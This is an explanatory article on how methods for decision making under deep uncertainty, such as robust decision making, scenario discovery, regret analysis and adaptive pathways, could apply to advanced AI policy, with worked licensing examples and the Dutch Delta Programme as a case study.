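# Policymaking under deep uncertainty about advanced AI

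## Deep uncertainty and how policy is planned under it

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes. The field of decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) develops methods for choosing policies under these conditions. Its practitioners have worked mainly on water, energy, transport and climate, where a reservoir or a rail line must serve for decades in circumstances nobody can forecast well. Governments that write rules for advanced AI face a similar problem over a much shorter period. Capabilities change within months, and the people who follow them most closely disagree about what the systems will be able to do in three years.

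RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an overview from the American research institute where much of this work began, defines uncertainty as deep when experts or stakeholders lack or dispute at least one of three things: the conceptual models that relate a system's driving forces, the probability distributions for its key variables, or the way to value different outcomes. All three are missing or disputed in AI policy.

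One source of deep uncertainty is disagreement about models. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, initially based its predictions on "time horizon", the length of the software tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need for them. The group writes that people disagree strongly about how far this trend runs faster than exponentially as training improves, and that the answer can change the predictions enormously. In a hypothetical example, a time horizon that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years. If the first doubling instead takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite at five years. After three doublings the two curves are less than two months apart, so early data would hardly distinguish them.

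A similar but broader dispute concerns how fast AI will change society. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a cluster of views in which AI soon automates AI research, the resulting feedback loop produces systems far beyond human ability, and the world changes very shortly afterwards. Electricity and the internet, by contrast, took decades to change how people live. A minister who expects AI to follow that slower pattern would plan on having time to adjust schools and labour law, rather than the few years the feedback loop might allow.

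The best evidence on probabilities comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey round from April and May 2026 that asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the useful tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by the end of 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. This range reflects a single expert's uncertainty, but experts also disagree with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *The Longitudinal Expert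 AI Panel* (2025) that, across the panel's questions, disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts, and the experts' own individual uncertainty accounts for the other half.

People would still disagree about values even if they all accepted the same forecast. In the 2026 wave, 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, and 68.4% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least two in five of them expect both. More data about AI will not settle how much of that loss is worth accepting for a given gain.

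This differs from risk in the narrow sense economists have used since Frank Knight's 1921 work, where the probabilities are known. A life insurer cannot predict which customers will die this year, but it can predict fairly closely how many will, because it has long records of similar people. Pilditch (2024) notes in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* that psychologists who study reasoning also build known probabilities into their experiments, using balls drawn from urns and cards from decks. The probabilities for advanced AI cannot be worked out in these ways, because there is no record of earlier arrivals of AGI to count from.

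### Predict, then act

The usual way to bring analysis into policy is to forecast the future and then pick the best response to it, a sequence that DMDU researchers call "predict, then act". *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks* gives its formal version: from the set of available acts, select the act *a* with the highest expected reward *R(a)*. Written out, with *s* for a possible state of the world, *p(s)* for its probability and *u(a, s)* for the value of doing *a* in that state, the sum is

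R(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

When many people have a stake, analysts often let *R* be a weighted sum of their individual utilities. The three parts of deep uncertainty correspond to three gaps in this formula. Without an agreed model, nobody can say what *a* leads to in state *s*. Without agreed probabilities, there is no single *p*. A dispute about values leaves open *u* or the weights on different people's utilities.

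If an analyst fills the gaps with best estimates, the formula still returns an answer, but the resulting advice can mislead. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe two failures: gridlock, in which the parties argue over projections and never get to the solutions, and overconfidence, in which they choose a solution that fails when the future turns out differently.

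Lempert and colleagues give the example of American terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers dropped terrorism cover for commercial property, and in 2002 Congress passed an act under which the federal government backs them against very large losses. When the act came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that renewing it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that, after a large attack, a future Congress would give uninsured owners nothing. RAND's analysts varied that compensation from nothing to the whole loss, alongside 16 other uncertain quantities, and found that at almost any level above zero the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the act. Lempert and colleagues say their analysis played a significant part in the debate, though they are judging their own method.

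The inputs to AI policy are also disputed. In November 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel brought together two AI researchers, Ege Erdil and the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

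Suppose a precaution costs a government one unit and would avert a loss of three units if the explosion comes. It is worth buying if the probability of the explosion is higher than one in three. Erdil's figure of 20% gives an expected saving of 0.6 units, so the government should decline. Kokotajlo's figure of at least 50% gives at least 1.5 units, so it should buy. An adviser who must settle on a probability before recommending anything would first have to resolve their disagreement. If the avoidable loss were ten units instead, the expected saving would be two units on Erdil's figure and at least five on Kokotajlo's, and both should favour buying. This is close to what happened in their conversation. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed that the situation calls for a sensible plan on either number.

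Policymakers have not been able to rely on forecasters to reach agreement, because forecasters keep changing their estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that his forecast had moved later the year before. Patel wrote in November 2026 that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more; *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) puts it at 2030 at the latest.

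A good general forecasting record also did not help much in choosing whom to believe. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class, a set of famously hard open questions, in about 2054. In a 2025 survey by Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The 2040 forecast allowed for an early success, so it was not strictly wrong, but if the solution stands, a ministry that had timed its preparations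 to 2040 would be more than a decade late.

Some forecasts held up. Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Forecasts are therefore informative, but policymakers in early 2025 had no agreed test for telling the good ones from the bad.

### From combat models to a field

The DMDU field grew partly out of an argument at RAND about the purpose of models. In the early 1980s, RAND analysts were building computer simulations of military campaigns. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and Britain sent a task force, sceptics inside RAND challenged the model builders to predict the war. The model builders declined, saying the simulations were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody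 trusted.

In 1993, Steven Bankes of RAND distinguished two kinds of model. One combines known facts into a substitute for the real system and, once validated, can support predictions. The other works out what would follow from a set of assumptions, and an analyst can run it under many sets without believing any one of them. Around the same time, RAND colleagues developed a planning method for the US Army for finding the assumptions that would make a plan fail if they proved wrong. RAND's work on long-term policy analysis, published in 2003, combined these ideas and tested policies over many simulated futures.

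A parallel line of work developed around Warren Walker at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. In 2001 he and two colleagues proposed adaptive policies, which combine immediate actions with a plan for changing course as information comes in. In the 2010s the two groups and others began meeting yearly in cities including Washington, Santa Monica and Delft, and "decision making under deep uncertainty" became the common name for their methods.

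The methods all reverse the order of analysis by starting with a proposed strategy instead of a prediction. Lempert, a RAND researcher and a founder of the field, compares the two approaches in a set of slides. Under "predict then act", the analyst predicts future conditions, identifies the best near-term decision, and then tests how sensitive that decision is to the conditions. Under "agree on decisions", a label he takes from a 2014 World Bank paper, the parties look for conditions in which a proposed strategy fails, then revise it. They need to agree on what to do, but can have different reasons for doing it.

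### Advice from experts who expect surprise

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) restates the case for planning under deep uncertainty in a period when Robert Lempert thinks some transformation of society is inevitable. He starts from seventy-five years of unprecedented growth in human activity and in its effects on the planet. Experts and decision makers alike are "sure to be surprised", and predictions made in such conditions can damage trust in the people who make them. Lempert would have experts work with several models at once, treat policy as something to learn from, and develop robust solutions together with the people who must live with them. A robust policy does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may be best in none.

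*How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (Lempert, 2025) argues that society needs experts more than ever because unaided intuition will fail. Lempert wants experts to stop asking what will happen and instead help identify policies that produce good outcomes "no matter what the future brings". That promises too much, because analysts can test a policy only against futures that somebody has thought to include, and a surprise, in Lempert's sense, is a future that nobody thought to include. A more defensible claim is that an expert who has looked for the ways a policy fails can tell a government more than one who has defended a single projection.

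His main subject is climate and the environment, and disruptive technology is secondary. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about government use of the most capable AI models. It argues that public governance cannot depend on one forecast of progress through 2030, and that agencies should instead track capabilities, sort uses by risk, attach conditions to those uses and revise the arrangement repeatedly.

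### The case for probabilities

Many decision theorists think it is a mistake to distinguish deep uncertainty from risk. They hold that a careful decision maker can always assign probabilities, if only rough ones, and should then choose the act with the highest expected value. The classic argument for this rests on a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954, which shows that anyone whose preferences among acts meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. In practice, a government that turns down the three-unit precaution above behaves as though the chance of an intelligence explosion were below one in three. If it refuses to state a number, it is still making that judgement but hiding it from criticism. An analyst using expected value can also give extra weight to terrible outcomes and count the value of keeping options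 open, so the method is less rigid than its critics sometimes suggest.

Two decades ago, climate scientists argued over whether to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published scenarios without saying how likely each was. According to the course notes *Deep Uncertainty*, Stephen Schneider objected that this omission caused confusion and that people who wanted to highlight the extremes could misuse the scenarios. He preferred uncertain probabilities to none. Lempert disagreed, arguing that a framework built on prediction and optimal policy was inadequate to the problem.

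A companion set of notes, also titled *Deep Uncertainty*, points out a more technical difficulty with measures of robustness. They combine a policy's results across scenarios, so they depend on which scenarios the analyst chose, and choosing a range of scenarios is equivalent to choosing a probability distribution. Averaging a policy's performance over ten futures gives each of them a weight of one tenth and every other future a weight of zero. If seven of the ten feature rapid AI progress, the average favours policies suited to rapid progress.

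Defenders of DMDU can accept much of this for a person deciding alone, but in public policy, people who disagree about the probabilities still have to decide together. Savage's theorem applies to one agent with one set of preferences, so it doesn't require either Erdil or Kokotajlo to adopt the other's figure. They could average the two figures, but weighting them equally assumes that both forecasters deserve equal trust, which is itself in dispute.

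The parties can then leave probabilities until they know which conditions make a proposal fail. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what one would have to believe in order to reject option A and choose option B. For the ten-unit precaution, the answer is a probability below one in ten. Neither Erdil nor Kokotajlo holds that belief, so they can stop arguing about the exact figure. For the three-unit precaution, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and no method will remove the disagreement. They have to bargain or find a policy that starts small and grows if the evidence supports Kokotajlo. The choice of scenarios also remains a problem, though letting opponents add their own futures to the test reduces it.

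### Five elements of planning

Planning under deep uncertainty draws on five elements, which organisations combine in different proportions. Participation brings in the people a policy will affect, who may know of harms the planners have missed and who have a claim to say which outcomes matter. People's values can change during the life of a policy, so planners re-examine them at intervals to check that the policy still serves ends the public would endorse. Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter to policy, and it is meant to give planners more time to respond. Scenarios are coherent accounts that each describe one plausible future, and planners test policies against them without claiming that any will come true. An adaptive plan states in advance what its owners will monitor, which findings will change the plan and how, so that a government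 can act while it is still uncertain and correct the policy later.

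## Testing AI policies across many simulated futures

Robust decision making (RDM) is RAND's method for finding where a proposed policy would fail. Analysts run the policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, look for what the bad results have in common, and use what they learn to design a better policy.

### Framing the decision and running the futures

Analysts first meet with the people who will make the decision and others it will affect. Together they list the uncertainties outside the decision makers' control, the policy options within it, and the measures of success. They also need a model, usually a computer simulation, of how the options and uncertainties affect those measures. For example, a government considering licences for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, might be uncertain how fast capabilities will grow and how many developers would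 move abroad. It might measure success by economic output and the number of serious accidents. The analysts' model would have to include how a licence requirement changes developers' behaviour and how that behaviour affects the accident rate.

The analysts then test every option in many simulated futures, each defined by a different combination of values for the uncertain inputs. They choose combinations that cover the range of plausible futures rather than concentrating on the likely ones. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), a philosophical assessment of RDM, describes an early case in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. Their model simulated a population of energy users who learn about new technologies from one another. It had thirty uncertain inputs, too many to try in every combination, so Robalino and Lempert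 used a search algorithm to find 1,611 combinations that differed as much as possible. All of these reproduced the economic growth and energy use of the previous fifty years, yet their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

Comparing raw results across such different futures can mislead, because some futures are bad whatever a government does. RDM analysts therefore often use regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there. With *u(a, s)* again standing for the value of policy *a* in state *s*,

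regret(a, s) = max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s)

where *b* ranges over all the options on the table, including *a* itself. If the results are costs, regret is the policy's cost minus the lowest cost that any option has in that future.

### A worked example

Suppose a government has three policy options for frontier AI and considers four futures, in which AI progress is slow or fast and its effects are benign or harmful. The invented figures below combine the damage AI does with the burden of the rules.

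| Option | Slow and benign | Fast and benign | Slow and harmful | Fast and harmful | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 | 80 |
| Licensing now | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Reporting now, licensing prepared | 3 | 5 | 13 | 35 | 15 |

The lowest costs in the four futures are 0, 0, 10 and 20. Having no new rules costs 100 in the fast and harmful future, 80 more than licensing would have cost there. Licensing now does worst, relative to the alternatives, when progress is fast and benign, because it costs 30 and the country did not need the protection. The prepared option's largest regret is 15, in the fast and harmful future. A government following the minimax regret rule, which keeps the worst regret as small as possible, would choose the prepared option, although that option does not have the lowest cost in any of the four futures.

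This result depends on how quickly the government can act. The figure of 35 assumes that licensing starts soon after serious harm appears. If it starts too late and the cost rises to 90, the prepared option's worst regret becomes 70, and immediate licensing has the lowest worst regret, at 30. Immediate licensing takes the lead once the cost of late licensing passes 50. The government therefore needs to work out whether it could bring licensing into force fast enough to stay under 50. Officials can shorten the delay by drafting the law and hiring the inspectors early, and they don't need a forecast of AI progress to start.

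### Finding what the failures have in common

With four futures, anyone can see where an option fails by looking at the table. With thousands, analysts use scenario discovery, in which an algorithm searches the results for simple descriptions of the futures where a policy misses its goal. One common algorithm starts with a box that contains every run. It then shaves thin slices off the sides, choosing each time the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the runs that remain. Two measures show how good a box is:

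coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prepared option fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. The algorithm finds a box of futures in which progress is fast and licensing takes more than nine months to start. The box contains 180 runs, 150 of them failures, so its coverage is 75% (150 of 200) and its density is about 83% (150 of 180). A smaller box would usually have a higher density but leave out more failures. Analysts also want a box that uses few inputs, so that people can understand it.

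*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a real case in which Groves and Lempert studied 24 strategies for supplying southern California with water, using a model with 16 uncertain inputs and a sample of 500 futures. Their base plan was the strategy that did best on the state's projections of demand. They set a limit on regret, counting the plan as failing in any future where another strategy beat it on cost by more than a set amount. They settled on two boxes, which used only 3 of the 16 inputs and together covered 75% of the failures, with densities of 63% and 61%. In the first, "Soft Landing", the plan builds more supply than the region needs, and in the second, "Rapid Growth", it builds too little.

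The two boxes describe the plan's failures only roughly. The plan succeeded in 39% of the runs inside "Rapid Growth", and a quarter of its failures lay outside both boxes. But the boxes let the water managers think about three variables instead of sixteen. Helgeson points out that experts also no longer have to put probabilities on every detail of the future, only on whether it falls inside a box. That would considerably narrow the argument about AI, where experts disagree about almost every input.

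### Comparing the options and trying again

Analysts can also show which beliefs would favour each option. In the worked example, let *p* be the probability of the fast and harmful future, and let the other three share the remaining probability equally. The expected costs are then

- no new rules: 10 + 90p
- licensing now: 20
- reporting now, licensing prepared: 7 + 28p

The prepared option has the lowest expected cost while *p* is below 13/28, or about 0.46, so an official who puts *p* at 5% and one who puts it at 40% can both support it. If licensing comes late, the prepared option's expected cost becomes 7 + 83*p*, which is the lowest only while *p* is below about 0.16, and the two officials would disagree. Being able to act quickly therefore makes agreement easier as well as reducing the damage.

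RDM can end without a single recommended policy. Its developers have written that it leaves decision makers with a few important trade-offs to weigh. They are also expected to go back and improve the options. If the prepared option failed because of delay, for example, a team might add a licensing law that parliament passes now and ministers can activate later, then run the whole analysis again.

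Robalino and Lempert found that a tax combined with subsidies was the better choice if serious climate damage and obstacles to the spread of new technology were both at least moderately likely. They had varied only a few of the thirty inputs to reach that finding. Finally, they used an algorithm to search the other inputs for futures that would contradict it, and found no plausible ones.

### Proposals to use the method for AI

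*Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, based on a 2022 talk for policy researchers, opened a series on the Effective Altruism Forum. A later post sketches how to apply the methods to AI governance. It proposes an agent-based model, a simulation in which actors follow their own rules and react to one another. The actors would include governments, AI companies, civil society groups and users.

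Analysts would first look for futures in which things go badly. They would then search for packages of measures that do well in those futures, using an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far. The algorithm keeps a package if no other package does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Finally, the analysts would test the remaining packages across tens of thousands of futures. The post outlines two possible models, one about fairness between demographic groups and one about existential risk from AI, and describes both as very rough.

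A separate 2026 proposal is for shared software, possibly with a consultancy to adapt it for individual think tanks. Its main example is a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The consequences for AI would depend on whether the factories survived, whether the United States had stockpiled chips, and whether the Dutch government would agree to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, among many other things. Ten such questions with three possible answers each give 59,049 combinations. A team writing a few scenarios by hand will miss nearly all of them, though many may call for the same response. The proposal reports no known use of this kind of modelling in AI governance and no known work on it.

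That still seems to be true of full RDM studies of public AI policy at the end of 2026, although some related work has appeared. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's guide to the method and a 2025 study that applied it to British state support for nuclear power. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) is closer to an RDM study. It simulates an organisation that must decide how much authority to give an AI system whose behaviour may be degraded, noisy, improving or reliable. It proposes a rule that cuts the system's authority when its behaviour deteriorates and restores it as the evidence improves, and compares this rule with simpler ones on the same simulated paths, much as an RDM analyst would. But the rule updates probabilities, so it needs a starting set of beliefs that the organisation accepts. A company can choose one, whereas a government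 has to deal with a public and experts who disagree about it.

### Using language models to build the models

Building a suitable model is often too expensive for RDM to be practical. Specialists may need a long time to turn people's ordinary-language descriptions of their problems into equations. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, could produce a first draft.

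The procedure has four steps. The language model first turns a plain description of the problem into a list of components, such as decisions, goals and uncertainties. It then suggests how other parties would see the same problem. For a polluted lake, these might be the government, residents and local industry owners, each with different decisions to make. In the third step it combines these perspectives into one model, and in the fourth it writes a program that existing software for exploratory analysis can run. People check the output against a checklist at each of the first three steps and test the program at the end.

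The researchers tried this on two hypothetical problems. In the first, a textbook case, a town earns money by polluting a lake, which is irreversibly damaged if pollution passes a certain level. In the second, a wind-power company bids against four rivals in an electricity market. The researchers had an acceptable model of each problem after a few rounds of correction.

This is encouraging for the cost of RDM, but AI policy would be a harder test. Pei and colleagues started with a full description of each problem and corrected the language model until its output matched. A team modelling AI and society would have no such description to check against. The researchers also chose the Instant version over the slower Thinking version partly because Thinking kept adding components that were not in the description. Those additions are a nuisance on a textbook problem, but on a new problem one of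 them might be the factor everyone had overlooked, so the people involved would have to judge which to keep.

*WhatIf* (2026) uses language models to simulate a large population. Several policymakers can explore the simulation together while it runs, and it is meant to help them reason as a group, not to forecast. The simulated people may not respond to a new law as real people would, so an RDM study that used them would need to vary their behaviour too.

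### The lack of a trusted model

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and argues that simplified models are useful for revealing unintended consequences and the ways people adapt to a rule. For example, if developers in some runs split up their training to stay below a licensing threshold, the people drafting the law can see that this is possible and close the gap. The runs do not show that real developers would do this. A water agency can check its model against decades of records, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI companies, governments and the public will affect one another, so it is reasonable to question how much even thousands of runs can teach.

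This is a good reply when the aim is to find failures. A single run in which a policy goes wrong can be useful even if the model is crude, because people can judge whether the story is plausible. The reply is weaker when analysts want to call a policy robust. If a model assumes that developers always obey their licence conditions, every run contains the same mistake, and more runs will not expose it. Robalino and Lempert could discard any future that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic data. Modellers of advanced AI can rule out much less, because they have only a few years of relevant history.

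Building several models on different assumptions would help, especially if critics of a policy build one of them. The 2026 software proposal acknowledges that think tanks planning independently tend to make different mistakes, but if they all adapt the same base model, an omission in it could lead them all to the same mistake.

*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* defends RDM and similar methods by comparing them with the realistic alternative. Someone may believe that the right policy is the one with the highest expected value and still think it unwise to choose policies by calculating expected values. Under deep uncertainty, a probability model good enough to compete with RDM would be enormously expensive, and reputable consultants often refuse to build one because they could not make it reliable. On this view, RDM is a heuristic, a practical procedure that often leads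 to good decisions at a bearable cost. The paper answers critics who say that RDM's decision rules are decades old by arguing that its guidance on the steps before the final choice is new, such as how to build the model and how to look for better options.

Little direct evidence shows that the procedure leads to good long-run decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the consequences of policies chosen this way will take decades to appear, and that existing evaluations cover how people use the tools and what they think of them. The case for RDM therefore rests mostly on argument. AI policy might produce evidence sooner, since the effects of some rules will appear within a few years.

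### Hidden judgements of likelihood

An average depends on which futures the analyst includes, so splitting one future into several can change which option has the lowest average cost. In the worked example, if the four futures count equally, the average cost is 14 for the prepared option and 20 for licensing now. Suppose an analyst then divides the fast and harmful future into three, one for deliberate misuse, one for accidents and one for loss of control over AI, and leaves the costs as they were. The averages across the six futures are 21 for the prepared option and 20 for licensing now, so the recommendation switches to licensing now without any new evidence about AI.

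Mogensen and Thorstad argue that this problem is fundamental, because an analyst who says one policy does well in "more" futures than another needs a way to measure the size of a group of futures, and that measure behaves like a probability. RDM analysts sometimes compare policies across a range of probability distributions instead, but the same problem can return. If one distribution gives the harmful future a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and the analyst treats the two as equally likely to be correct, the result is the same as a single estimate of 40%.

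Mogensen and Thorstad consider one way to avoid this problem. Perhaps the evidence about AI supports only a range of probabilities, not an exact one. In that case, no distribution within the range is the correct one, and counting distributions is not the same as assigning probabilities to them. They are unsure how many people this argument will persuade. They also point out that it does not help an analyst who counts futures, because exactly one future will happen.

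The objection therefore holds against any claim that a policy is best because it does well in most simulated futures. It is weaker when analysts report which beliefs would favour each option, as with the threshold of 0.46. Even that figure assumes that the other three futures are equally likely. Someone certain that AI will prove harmful should prefer licensing now, whatever the speed of progress, because it costs less than the prepared option in both harmful futures. Analysts can state such assumptions and let people change them.

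Judgements of likelihood also enter through the range that experts set for each input. Helgeson notes that an input with a wide range is more likely to appear in the boxes that scenario discovery finds. The choice of base plan also matters, because the boxes describe where that plan fails and may be less useful for judging other plans. Analysts can repeat the exercise with each option as the base plan. This shows the problem from several sides but may never produce one agreed picture of it. As a remedy, *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* suggests having experts write a common set of scenarios, as climate researchers do, and letting the people affected help choose among them.

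### Regret and extreme futures

Minimax regret avoids the problem of counting, because splitting a future into three identical ones leaves the worst regret unchanged. But it judges each option only by its largest regret, however unlikely the future that produces it. Suppose prepared licensing would come too late, and the fast and harmful future has a probability of only 1%. The prepared option then has an expected cost of about 8, against 20 for licensing now. Licensing now still has the lower maximum regret, and would even if the probability were one in a million. An advocate could therefore change the recommendation by adding a sufficiently extreme future to the list.

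RDM analysts usually don't apply the rule this strictly. They often look for the option that keeps regret below some limit in the widest range of futures. With a limit of 15, the prepared option passes in three of the four futures even when licensing comes late, and the other two options pass in two each. This reduces the influence of the extreme case but brings back the difficulties of counting futures.

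Another weakness of regret is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose someone proposes a moratorium on frontier AI, with costs of 70, 90, 40 and 0 in the four futures. Its worst regret is 90, so the government would reject it. But because it costs nothing in the fast and harmful future, the regret of every other option there rises by 20. The prepared option's worst regret rises from 15 to 35, which exceeds the unchanged 30 for licensing now. Adding the rejected moratorium would therefore make the government switch from the prepared option to licensing.

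Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which a losing candidate changes who wins. They recommend judging each policy against a fixed standard, so that its score does not depend on which other policies are considered. If the government decided that any cost above 50 was unacceptable, licensing now and the original prepared option would both pass in all four futures, whether or not the moratorium was an option. The late version of the prepared option would fail in one future. The government could then use other criteria, such as average cost, to choose between the policies that pass.

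They think a fixed standard is especially important where a catastrophe is possible. If every available policy led to disaster in some future, the least bad of them would have zero regret there, and analysts who looked only at regret would see no problem with it. By checking the policies against a fixed limit, they would see that the government has no acceptable option in that future and needs to look for one. Lempert and colleagues have defended regret because decision makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. That is a reasonable aim when all the results are tolerable. For the worst AI futures, a government would do better to check the fixed limit first and then use regret to compare the policies that stay within it.

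## Plans with warning signs and triggers: the Dutch Delta Programme and AI

In the licensing example, the option that requires reporting now and keeps licensing ready is a simple adaptive plan. It names in advance the findings that will change the policy, so it commits the government to more than a general promise to keep the matter under review would.

### The parts of an adaptive plan

The basic policy is what the government does from the first day, in this case requiring developers to report on their frontier models. Planners look for the assumptions that would make the policy fail if they proved false. The reporting policy assumes that developers report honestly and that there will be some warning before serious harm spreads. A hedge is a measure the government takes at the start in case an assumption fails. For example, it could train licensing inspectors early, even though it may never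 need them.

The rest of the plan deals with later changes. A signpost is an indicator that planners watch to see whether their assumptions still hold, such as the number of serious AI incidents per quarter. A trigger is the value of the signpost at which a response begins, such as three incidents. The response may be a prepared action, such as bringing into force a licensing law that parliament has already passed. If the signpost's value could mean several things, the response may only be an unscheduled review. Prepared actions can also relax a policy, for instance by ending the reporting duty for small developers after two quiet years.

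Adaptive pathways extend this idea to a long sequence of policies. Planners first work out the conditions in which each policy would stop meeting its goal. Suppose a storm barrier can protect a city until the sea has risen 60 cm. The sea would reach that level in 100 years if it rose 6 mm a year, or in 40 years if it rose 15 mm a year. People who disagree about the rate can still agree on the 60 cm limit. Planners then map the options for what to do next, such as building a higher barrier, closing off the water with a dam and pumps, or moving homes away from the water. Some early choices rule out later options, a problem known as lock-in. If the city allows houses right behind a dike, it cannot widen the dike later without demolishing them.

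A replacement barrier also takes time to build, so the trigger has to come well before the 60 cm. Let *L* be the time that action takes and *R* the time between reviews. In the worst case the sea passes the trigger just after a review, so the authority loses *R* before it notices and then needs *L* to act. For a steady rise,

trigger = danger level − yearly rise × (L + R)

When construction takes 25 years and reviews happen every six years, the trigger is about 41 cm if the sea rises 6 mm a year and 13.5 cm if it rises 15 mm a year.

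### How the Delta Programme works

The Delta Programme is the national plan for floods and fresh water in the Netherlands, where many people live below the level of the rivers and the sea. Its website, Deltaprogramma (2026), lists three goals for 2050. Everyone behind the dikes should have basic protection against flooding, the country should be able to withstand water shortages, and its towns and land should suit the changed climate. National "delta decisions" set the general direction, and each area has its own preferred strategy. A government commissioner, currently Co Verdaas, sends recommendations to the cabinet every year.

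An advisory body called the Signal Group looks for reasons to change the plan. Its task is to track physical and economic conditions, knowledge and technology, and political and social preferences, and to advise the commissioner each year on how to respond (Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma, 2024). Because it tracks preferences, the group can detect changes in values as well as rising water. Its 2024 signals included climate tipping points, the maximum sea-level rise at different levels of emissions, and trends in the flow of north-west European rivers.

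The group has not always had a secure place in the programme. An evaluation published in Deltaprogramma (2022) recommended giving it a visible position and reconsidering its mandate. The response in Deltaprogramma (2024) kept the group's organisation light and confirmed its original task. The group's findings remain advice, so somebody has to judge whether a signal justifies a new strategy.

Most changes of strategy come from a scheduled review every six years. The first review led to updated decisions and strategies, published in the Delta Programme's 2021 plan. The second began in mid-2023, and Verdaas presented the results in September 2026. According to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, a statement from the regional water authority HHNK, the review identified where existing choices still hold, where they need improvement or adjustment, and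 where the country should prepare alternatives. The review looked ahead to 2050 and to 2100 and beyond.

The review concluded that the Netherlands cannot continue on its present course. Deltaprogramma (2026) explains that works on the main rivers, lakes and coast are no longer enough, so regional water systems and land use must change too. The review also created a development agenda and a knowledge agenda to prepare for large decisions that the country cannot or need not take yet, such as how to respond to extreme sea-level rise. Under the new plan, the authorities will guard against lock-in by reserving space along all the large waters for future dike reinforcement.

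Some of the preparation has to start decades ahead. The storm-surge barriers will reach the end of their lives in the second half of this century, and DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that the review recommends starting work now towards replacing the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam. The review also calls for new pumps at IJmuiden, costing around €2 billion, so that river water can still drain into the sea as it rises. In the most vulnerable areas, farmers may have to change their crops as salt water moves inland.

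### Delays and costs

The Netherlands now spends just over €11 billion a year, about 1% of GDP, on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing, and Verdaas says the share must rise to at least 2%. Even then, he expects climate change to cause some damage that the country cannot prevent. The Delta Programme had already warned in an earlier edition of its plan that too little money was set aside, mainly because more dikes needed strengthening than planners had thought.

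The plan has been hard to carry out. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) found that nearly three quarters of the measures from the first freshwater phase (2015 to 2021) were late, and those in the main water system were late by three years on average. Spending reached €513 million against a budget of €365 million. The minister had regarded these measures as easy to carry out, and many were already in preparation before the programme adopted them. A system for continuously measuring the flow along a stretch of the Rhine's Nederrijn–Lek branch came four years late, so planners lacked one of their instruments during that time.

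The auditors also want more specific objectives for freshwater shortages. Without them, nobody can say exactly when a strategy has stopped meeting its goal, so a pathway has no clear point at which to change. Measures often ran on schedule when the minister helped pay for them and regional authorities joined the planning early enough.

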